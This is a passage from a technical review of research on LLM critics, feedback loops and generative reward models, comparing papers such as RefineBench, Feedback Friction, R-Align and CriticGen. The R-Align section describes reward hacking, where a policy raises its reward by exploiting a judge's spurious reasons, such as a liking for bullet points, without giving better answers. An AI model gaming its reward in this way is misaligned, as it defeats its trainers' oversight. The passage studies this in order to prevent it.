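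### What the models were missing

A model that can't improve its answer on its own may be unable to detect its mistakes, or it may lack the examiner's criteria. Lee and colleagues tested this with two models by giving each the whole checklist without marking which items its answer had failed.

| What the model receives | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 5 | Llama 3.1 70B, turn 2 | Llama 3.1 70B, turn 5 |
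|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.7 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| The whole checklist | 70.7 | 75.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Only the failed items, updated each turn | 76.4 | 94.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

Giving the models the whole checklist at the second turn helped almost as much as giving them the list of items they had failed. When they could see the criteria, they could apparently work out most of what they had left out. So an inability to find errors only partly explains why they didn't improve without help. They also didn't know the criteria, and no critic, however good, could predict all ten of an examiner's requirements for an essay question.

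The later turns show that specific verdicts help. After the second turn, the models given the whole checklist received no new information and improved by 3 to 5 points, while those told which items they still failed improved by 18 and 27 points.

In another test, Lee and colleagues showed the models only half of each checklist. The models satisfied the items they were shown and made little progress on the rest. This is a good control for the effect of an extra attempt, because both halves apply to the same revised answer. If trying again were enough, the hidden items should have improved too. The ordinary self-refinement results are a weaker control, since the models were not told that anything was wrong and typically chose to stop around the third or fourth turn.

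A leaked answer is harder to rule out. In the pen problem, a critic could write "the answer should be 31", and the generator could copy it. The revision would then be correct even if the critic hadn't explained the mistake and the generator hadn't understood it. RefineBench's feedback uses the same items that GPT-4.1 uses for grading. Many of those items came from a reference answer, so some may state part of the expected result. The guided scores therefore measure how well a generator does with a nearly complete list of requirements, which no ordinary critic has.

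### Near-ideal feedback that still fails

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took more care to hide the answer from the generator, and their results are less encouraging for it. A model attempts a problem, and if its answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes feedback with access to the correct answer, all previous attempts and, for some datasets, a full solution. The model can make up to ten attempts. Since correct answers are never revised, accuracy cannot fall between attempts.

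A program replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the feedback. On multiplication problems, it also hides the intermediate products, because the model would otherwise only have to add them. On other problems, the feedback can still include most of the solution. This makes failures more striking, but it also makes successes hard to interpret, because the model may have followed the given steps without learning where it went wrong.

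Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. They compared the models' accuracy with a target, which was the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. The best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% when the multiplication used the rules of base 16.

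To measure what the content of the feedback adds, the researchers also tested the Llama models with only the message that their answer was wrong. This controls for the extra attempts and the verdict. After the last round, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with full feedback, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than with the bare message. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference was ten problems. So the content helped considerably, though these experiments can't separate the effect of explaining the error from the effect of giving steps of the solution.

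The GPQA results look better than they are because each question has only four options. Maverick reached 96.5% with full feedback and 85.9% with the bare message. But a solver that picked a letter at random ten times would be right at least once on 94% of the questions, and one that crossed out each rejected option would need at most four attempts. Jiang and colleagues noticed on similar tests that models often stayed with one or two options after being told they were wrong. This is clear evidence of a fault in the generator, because crossing out a rejected option requires no explanation from the critic.

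Part of the problem may have been that the Llama models generated their answers at temperature zero. Raising the temperature after each failure made little difference. It worked better to sample 25 answers, discard those the model had already tried and choose one of the rest at random, but accuracy stayed below the target.

### Who was at fault in the remaining errors

Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify why the remaining errors had survived. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and model, to the solver ignoring good feedback. Two human annotators agreed with its classifications on 96% of a sample. Some of the percentages come from very few problems. For example, the 85.7% to 14.3% split for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA would fit six errors to one.

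The same classification also shows how hard it is to write good feedback. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed 25% to 31% of the remaining errors to wrong or unclear feedback, although GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer when it wrote the feedback.

Even the feedback that counted as good wasn't always helpful. In one published example of a model resisting feedback, the multiple-choice question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, which was wrong according to the answer key. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was to identify the cereal that researchers first targeted for higher yields, and Scout chose wheat again. That description fits wheat quite well, since Norman Borlaug's work on wheat was among the earliest successes. The answer key may be wrong, and the feedback gave Scout little reason to change its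 answer.

This example suggests one reason why Feedback Friction and RefineBench support different conclusions. A critic can describe a faulty step in a calculation without revealing the result, but on a factual question the only useful feedback may be the answer, which Feedback Friction's rules forbid. RefineBench's feedback can name the missing content. Feedback Friction's stronger evidence comes from AIME, where the feedback could draw on a full solution and o4-mini found no fault with the feedback in any of the remaining errors.

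They also looked at whether the resistance came from the model's confidence in its first answer, the number of steps in the problem or the popularity of the people or things in the question. None of these explained it, and different models got stuck on different questions. They leave the cause open.

### How much of the help is the verdict

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the clearest comparison of verdicts, explanations and solutions. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways. It might reverse a cause and its effect, delete an essential detail, swap one name for another or invert a condition. For example, a database command to delete inactive users could become one to delete all users.

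Gemini 3 Flash planted the error and wrote the feedback on it, so the feedback describes a real fault. Either Gemini 3 Flash or the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answer once, with one of three kinds of feedback or with only a request to improve it. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash revises | Qwen3-8B revises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
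| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each row adds one kind of information while the number of attempts stays the same. For Qwen3-8B, the bare verdict accounts for 10 of the 32 points gained, the description of the error for 6, and the fix, which gives the model the solution, for 15, almost half. For Gemini 3 Flash, each step added about 3 points. These shares are rough because the two middle rows come from only 400 cases each. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give different figures elsewhere for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix.

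Planted errors like these are usually local, and changing a single word may fix them. A wrong approach to a proof would probably need more explanation. The researchers also tested 1,000 comments that real users had made in conversations. The share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But their automatic grader agreed poorly with people on these cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

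### A judge that misses the correction

When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the damaged answers, it preferred the revision written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Taken alone, this result would suggest that feedback makes a strong model's answers worse. Liu, Zhang and Choi drew a similar conclusion in 2025, when a reward model preferred answers regenerated without the user's feedback.

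Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judge is the problem. In the 205 cases where the revision with feedback fixed the planted error and the other revision didn't, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. With real user comments, the figure was 34%. The judge did better on Qwen3-8B's revisions of the damaged answers, at 80.9%, probably because errors that are too hard for a small model are easier for a large one to detect.

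A further test supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. JudgeBench shows the same link between solving and judging. Feedback is most useful on errors that a model can't find alone, and a judge of similar ability tends to miss those errors too.

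Closed-loop scores can therefore understate the value of a critique when another model grades the revision. CriticEval's language tasks and AlpacaEval in JETTS both use model graders. Programs that run tests or compare final answers don't have this weakness.

### Changing one model at a time

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique computer programs. Before training it, they paired generators and critics of three sizes from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The critics could see the results of running each program, so they had accurate information about whether and how it failed. The table shows the relative change in the number of CodeContests problems solved after one critique.

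| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

In the bottom row, the same generator did better with better critics. In the last column, the same critic helped the largest generator most and didn't help the smallest. The critic and the generator therefore both seem to matter. However, CodeContests consists of hard competition problems, and the percentages are consistent with each generator solving only about ten at first. The −11% would then be a change of one problem, and the +50% a change of five.

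Another comparison uses the same generator and the same test results in both conditions. When the 32-billion-parameter generator received the raw test results, it solved 8.97% of the problems, up from 7.88% at the start. When the same model first turned those results into a written critique, it solved 11.76%. With the raw results, the generator already had an accurate verdict and a second attempt, so the further gain must come from the critique or from the extra reasoning the model did while writing it.

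### Rewarding the critic when the revision works

Xie and colleagues then trained a critic that receives only the problem and the program. The critic started as a copy of the generator, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which stayed unchanged. Each critique has an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The training data were 18,820 programming problems with tests.

In the first stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques that the model had written with the test results in view. In the second, it learned by reinforcement. It wrote eight critiques of the same program, and the generator revised the program once for each. A critique earned a reward *R* of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training signal for each critique is its advantage over the group:

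A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward of the eight critiques and σ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the two critiques that led to passing revisions get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

This method removes much of the credit that a critique would get just because the generator had an extra attempt. Every critique in the group gets one revision by the same generator, so when the generator can fix a problem without help, all the critiques get the same reward. Luck still affects the rewards, but its effect should average out over many problems.

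The results on CodeContests separate verdicts from useful critiques unusually well. The last three columns are percentages of all programs.

| Critic | F1 of its verdicts | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs spoiled | Programs that pass after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.19 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 68.55 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After both stages | 69.10 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

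Training the critic by imitation made its verdicts much more accurate but didn't raise the final pass rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate by 3.4 points, though it hardly changed the accuracy of the verdicts. Without seeing test results, the trained critic did as well as the untrained critic that could see them. At least for this model, more accurate verdicts weren't enough to produce better revisions, and they weren't the main reason for the later gain.

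The reward doesn't require a correct diagnosis, though. In one published example, a program had to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counted each group correctly and added the totals, so it double-counted the substrings in both groups. The trained critic marked the program as incorrect and mentioned the overlap. But it also falsely claimed that the program skipped some substrings, and it advised checking every substring with nested loops. A program that followed this advice could give the right answer, but more slowly than one that subtracted the overlap.

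The wider results fit this example. Revisions after the trained critic's advice differed more from the original programs than revisions after self-critique, and on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.54% to 16.61%. The critic may often work by getting the generator to write a new program. Xie and colleagues didn't include a group that simply tried again, so we can't tell how much of the gain a fresh attempt would have produced. Their prompt told critics not to provide direct solutions, but a critique that gave away the algorithm would still earn the full reward, and they didn't measure how often critiques did so.

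### Whether the training carries over

A critic might learn to write critiques that help only the generator it was trained with. Xie and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write and revise the programs. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed after one critique.

| Generator and benchmark | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 |
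| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 |

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, where five rounds of critique raised the pass rate to 25.45%. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did, after both one round and five. On MBPP+, which has easier problems, the trained critic mainly avoided making results worse. So a critic can learn to help a stronger generator than the one it trained with, but the results are mixed and cover only one other generator, so they don't establish that this is reliable.

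Although the critic was trained only on programming problems, it also scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xie and colleagues had the critic write several critiques of each answer and counted the favourable verdicts, so they didn't follow JudgeBench's original scoring rule.

### CriticGen: learning to advise and rewrite together

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained critics by imitation alone in *CriticGen*. One model writes a set of criteria for each question and answer. For each criterion, a second model writes a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The second model is therefore both critic and generator, as in RealCritic, so the experiment doesn't hold the generator fixed.

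GPT-5 wrote the 1.18 million training examples for the second model. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer the same score as GPT-5. This checks the verdict, but an example with a poor reason or suggestion could still be kept if all three models agreed on the score.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these data raised the correlation between its scores and the reference scores from 0.64 to 0.95. As in Xie and colleagues' imitation stage, the model's rewrites improved much less than its verdicts. GPT-5 rated 73.2% of the rewrites better than the original answers, up from 69.5% before training, and 6.7% worse, down from 10.8%. A 14-billion-parameter Mistral model without this training improved 73.8% of the answers.

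Du and colleagues also trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model without some of the written parts. The full version improved 73.5% of the answers, while one that only rewrote them improved 62.4%. Both had the same criterion and one attempt, so an extra attempt doesn't explain the difference. But the version without the reason improved 60.5%, and the one without the suggestion 61.6%, both slightly worse than the version that only rewrote the answers. If each part contributed useful information, these results should fall between those of the full and rewrite-only versions.

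The suggestions also specify what to add, such as a missing step, so they can contain much of the correction. GPT-5 graded the rewrites, one criterion at a time, and it also wrote the examples that the model imitates. Du and colleagues don't report how many final answers became correct, and a rewrite can become clearer and still reach the wrong result.

They didn't give the critiques to a separate generator either. They tested transfer only on scoring, using Feedback Bench, a benchmark from outside the training data. The correlation there rose from 0.752 to 0.756, so most of the improvement in scoring didn't carry over.

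## Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, and what they do in training

A policy never sees the judge's reasons during training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested whether those reasons still matter when the verdicts are accurate, using two generative reward models that are almost equally accurate on three sets of paired answers. The sets are HelpSteer3, which has people's labels and written comments; RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench; and PPE-Preference, the human-preference part of PPE.

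| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

The researchers used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if the reward model preferred its answer and −1 if not. It also received −1 if its answer was much longer than the other one.

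The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The RRM-32B run shows what researchers call reward hacking, where the policy learns to raise its reward without giving better answers.

### Spurious correctness and fidelity

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the rationales. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and gives its advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because the list is easy to scan.

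The verdict on this pair is correct despite the bad reason. But during training, the policy writes new answers and could earn the same reward by adding bullet points to the lecture.

A correct verdict with reasons that don't match a reference rationale is an instance of spurious correctness. Lai and colleagues measure how common it is, and also how often the verdict and the reasons are both right, which they call the fidelity score:

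spurious correctness = correct verdicts with mismatched reasons / all correct verdicts

fidelity = correct verdicts with matching reasons / all pairs

Fidelity is therefore verdict accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, the two reward models score

RRM-32B: 74.7 × (1 − 0.590) = 30.6

Qwen3-14B: 74.1 × (1 − 0.400) = 44.5

RRM-32B is 0.6 points ahead in accuracy but almost 14 points behind in fidelity. It also scores lower on RewardBench 2 (56.0 versus 70.2) and PPE-Preference (24.5 versus 41.1).

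### Making and comparing the reference rationales

Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it merges three people's comments on a pair into one explanation. It has to accept the errors they report, and when the three people disagree, it gives objective errors more weight than matters of taste.

RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference provide only a label, so Gemini sees which answer won and has to explain why. It looks for important differences first. If there are none, it is instructed to justify the label by minor ones such as tone, brevity or formatting. Gemini therefore justifies wrong labels too, and a judge that gives the same bad reason gets credit.

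Gemini also does the comparison. It identifies the decisive factors in the reference, then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them and is consistent with the reference. A rationale fails if it complains about tone when the reference cites a mathematical error, or if it only says vaguely that one answer is more detailed. Unlike the reference-based grades in CriticEval and MetaCritique, this decision allows no partial credit.

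To check the grading, people also judged whether 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3 matched Gemini's references. Measured against their decisions, Gemini's F1 was 0.904, but a grader that approved every rationale would score 0.75 if 60% of the sample matched, as in the full set. Because people used Gemini's references too, the check doesn't establish that the references gave the right reasons.

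### Rewarding verdicts alone

Lai and colleagues then trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B using two different rewards. The first was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second, used in R-Align, was 1 only if the verdict was correct and the rationale matched the reference. They used gpt-oss-120b to check for matches during training because Gemini would have cost too much for so many comparisons.

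The table gives each reward model's results on HelpSteer3. The last column is the average score, over eight benchmarks, of a Qwen3-8B policy trained with that reward model. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

| Reward model | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts rewarded | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4 | 57.6 |
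| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts rewarded | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the 14-billion-parameter model more accurate but worsened its reasons. Its spurious correctness rose by 6.9 points on HelpSteer3 and by about 9 on each of the other sets. The smaller model's reasons did not consistently worsen. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3, and on RewardBench 2 its fidelity rose from 62.4 to 66.1 because its verdicts improved so much.

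Worse reasons didn't always produce a worse policy. Verdict-only training lowered the larger reward model's fidelity on all three sets, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained with the original model.

The best evidence for R-Align comes from the two trained 8-billion-parameter reward models. They had the same starting point and training data, and their verdict accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on any of the three sets. The policy trained with the R-Align version averaged 2.1 points higher than the policy trained with the other. It did better on six of the eight benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (64.2% against 58.3%), but worse on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The paper gives a single score per benchmark, without error margins, so some of these differences could be noise.

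R-Align's reward also carries more information than a label. Each reference identifies what Gemini, a much stronger model, treated as decisive. Some of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's criteria, which a developer could also teach by training the reward model to imitate the references. The experiment doesn't compare R-Align with that kind of training.

### How many policies are behind the correlations

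Lai and colleagues report that the policies' average scores correlate very strongly with fidelity but only weakly with verdict accuracy. These correlations appear to be based on seven policies: the six in the table above and the one trained with RRM-32B.

The policy trained with RRM-32B strongly affects the correlations because it failed so badly while its reward model's accuracy was about average. Readers can recalculate the correlations for the other six policies from the published scores.

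| Measure of the reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy, as published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, as published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every set, but the gap on HelpSteer3 shrinks from 0.58 to 0.08. With six policies, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with true values from about zero to nearly 1. So the case against verdict accuracy depends heavily on one failure, the collapse with RRM-32B. RRM-32B differs from the other reward models in size and training as well as fidelity, and any of these differences could have caused the collapse.

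The six remaining reward models aren't independent cases. Three came from Qwen3-8B and three from Qwen3-14B, and the two with the highest fidelity had trained on Gemini's references.

### One model in three roles

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded the rationales and was also one of the judges tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two sets. A low figure is to be expected when a model grades its own rationales against references it wrote.

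Other developers' models also did well. GPT-5 with thinking had 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking had 12.5%, compared with 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Lai and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that most pairs have one main reason for the preference, so a strict match rarely penalises a valid alternative. That is plausible, but strong models could also agree because they have similar preferences.

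They also conclude that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. It did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose on all three sets, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3.

A different set of references can change the figures considerably. In Lai and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 12.4%. Wang and colleagues compared the same model's critiques with the human-written ones for HelpSteer3's validation pairs, and found that 26.1% of its correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The samples and matching rules also differed, so the references alone don't explain the gap. But a rate of spurious correctness is hard to interpret without knowing whose reasons the judge had to match.

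### Comparing judges with people's own reasons

A judge can guess a verdict far more easily than a generator can guess an answer. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely solved mathematics problems through invalid reasoning. But on paired answers, the rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small specialised reward model.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also uses people's comments from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits the comments into three to seven concrete points per pair, each judge lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches the two lists. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers. The best of 19 judges scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

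In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, although the second also omitted a required idea. o3 identified three of these four points. o3-mini chose the same answer but identified none of them. It cited the emoji, the labelled options and the words "Under 100 Characters" in the heading as strengths, and it didn't check the length of the advertisements.

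This study independently supports the claim that rewarding verdicts alone can harm a judge's reasons. Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on the HelpSteer3 pairs, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative-writing pairs that other people had annotated. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The test did not use Gemini, and replacing the model that matched the reasons hardly changed the scores.

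The study's alternative reward multiplies the verdict score, 1 or 0, by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. To compute average precision, take the fraction of the judge's reasons so far that match human reasons at each match, add these fractions, and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave three reasons and the judge lists four. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If its third and fourth match, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. When the researchers rewarded the reasons without the verdict, the judge's verdicts stopped agreeing with its reasons.

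With the combined reward, consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above its level before training. The researchers then trained one policy with this reward model and another with the verdict-only version. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the first policy scored 69.1% and the second 62.0%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

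Wang and colleagues use a milder reward. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main points overlap sufficiently with those of a human critique. Most preference data have no human critiques, so they train another model to predict the bonus and keep training it as the judge changes. Their judge used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than a version rewarded only for its verdicts, which used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often.

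They also trained two policies, one of them with the critique-supervised reward model, and had four models compare the answers on Arena-Hard v2. On average, the policy trained with that reward model won 52.3% of comparisons and the other won 39.4%. The lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under 6 with two Chinese models. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

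Both studies therefore replicate the finding that supervising a reward model's reasons leads to a better policy, and both use reasons that came from people. Neither replicates the correlation between fidelity and policy quality, because each compares only two trained policies. The studies also overlap, since both teams worked at Alibaba and all three studies use HelpSteer3.

Neither study keeps verdict accuracy constant. The reward model in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for the verdict-only version. Wang and colleagues' small reward model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique bonus. (I calculated 63.4% from the seven scores in their paper, which prints an overall score of 64.8%.) The policies may have improved because the verdicts were better, and the reasons may have mattered only while the reward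 model itself was being trained. The two 8-billion-parameter models in *R-Align* remain the closest comparison at equal accuracy.

### Scoring reasons without a reference

A rationale can be sound without resembling the reference. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid references and score each rationale on three qualities:

- Soundness: whether its claims are true and follow from the evidence it cites.
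- Coverage: whether it deals with the differences that matter. Another model lists these beforehand, without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support: whether its verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

The final score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero.

In one example, the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer gives 6.62 hours, which is correct. The other converts metres per second into metres per hour by dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and arrives at about five minutes. Two rationales choose the correct answer. The first rationale identifies the conversion error and scores 0.98. The second accepts five minutes as correct and prefers the 6.62-hour answer partly for its presentation. It gets 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1 for decision support, and its overall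 score is the cube root of their product, or 0.49.

Sun and colleagues train the judge to prefer the better of two rationales with the same correct verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of comparisons it got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The pairs also improved a score for how well the judge's reasons agreed with people's reasons on HelpSteer3, although the training used no human explanations.

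These results support the claim that supervising reasons can improve verdicts. They don't test R-Align's main finding, because Sun and colleagues didn't use their judges to train a policy.

One weakness of the scoring is that GPT-4o-mini supplies the list of important differences. In a test on 500 cases, it found only 29% of the issues that people had identified. Wang and colleagues' small check on 49 critiques also suggests that references help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided whether a critique was sound in 73% of cases without a human critique for comparison and in 92% with one. Checking claims and conclusions separately may work better than making one overall decision, but neither paper compares the two approaches.

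The study also tested the 8-billion-parameter R-Align model, which kept the same choice on only 72.2% of HelpSteer3 pairs when the answers swapped places. On JudgeBench it was right in both orders for 48.6% of pairs, compared with 48.3% for a Qwen3-8B judge that Sun and colleagues trained on verdicts alone. So a judge can learn to give reasons closer to the references and still be sensitive to position.

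### Giving the verdict before the critique

Judges usually write their reasons before their verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that order is best for training. They used medical and scientific questions, each with a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

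The judge gave a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or only a verdict. The experiments used two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b. With two test sets in each of two domains, this made 16 settings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies.

Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties. The benefit came almost entirely with the weaker judge. The middle columns give the average change in the policies' scores, in points out of 100, compared with writing the critique first.

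| Judge | Verdict, then critique | Verdict only | Settings where verdict, then critique was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.8 | +0.8 | 8 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | less than +0.1 | −0.2 | 4 of 8 |

The 16 settings amount to fewer than 16 independent tests because each trained policy was tested twice. Zhang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Putting the verdict first improved the score on three of four test sets but lowered it by 3.5 points on the fourth, which made the average slightly lower.

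### How a wrong critique misleads the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Suppose a judge checks the correct solution to the pen problem, 36 − 5 = 31. If it first writes that the 5 should be added, it will probably call the solution incorrect, because that verdict fits what it has written. If it had given its verdict first, it might have called the solution correct.

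Whether a critique helps the verdict therefore depends on how often the critique is sound. In an invented example, a judge is right 70% of the time without a critique, 95% of the time after a sound critique and 20% of the time after a wrong one. If 80% of its critiques are sound, writing them first raises its accuracy to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80%. If only 60% are sound, its accuracy falls to 65%. The break-even point is about 67%. A weak judge is more likely to be below that point, which would fit the table.

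*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a similar pattern when a separate model wrote the critique. In three of its five pairings, criticism from a stronger model made a weaker judge's verdicts on code and logic problems more accurate. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once these judges saw the criticism, they checked the answers much less often and treated the critic's claims as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with the idea that a critique helps only if it is more reliable than the judge's unaided verdict, or if the judge checks it.

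Zhang and colleagues offer this kind of anchoring only as a possible explanation, and their results limit how much it can explain. A critique written after the verdict can't change that verdict, so judges that wrote one should have given much the same rewards as judges that wrote no critique, apart from any effect of the different instructions. Yet with the weaker judge, the resulting policies differed by an average of 1.0 point, more than half of the 1.8-point advantage of writing the critique after the verdict rather than before it. Having to justify a verdict afterwards might make a judge more careful, or the difference might be chance variation between training runs.

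### Whether the two findings conflict

The results on order are compatible with *R-Align*. Lai and colleagues kept the rationale before the verdict and improved its content, while Zhang and colleagues changed where the rationale appeared. If bad reasons make a judge's verdicts less accurate, a developer can train the judge to write better reasons or have it give the verdict first. Zhang and colleagues' weaker judge was also much smaller than any of the reward models in *R-Align*, and no one had trained it to give better reasons.

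Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a general claim that better judgements produce better policies. They replaced the true-or-false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four combinations of policy and domain. In seven of the eight combinations across both judges, the critiques supported the ratings less consistently than they supported the verdicts. Even so, the ratings from gpt-oss-20b produced a better policy than its verdicts did in seven of eight settings.

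The likely reason is that ratings separate answers more finely. The policy learns from differences in reward among eight attempts, as did the critic that Xie and colleagues trained, and true-or-false verdicts produced more ties. A less accurate reward can therefore be more useful if it distinguishes between more answers.

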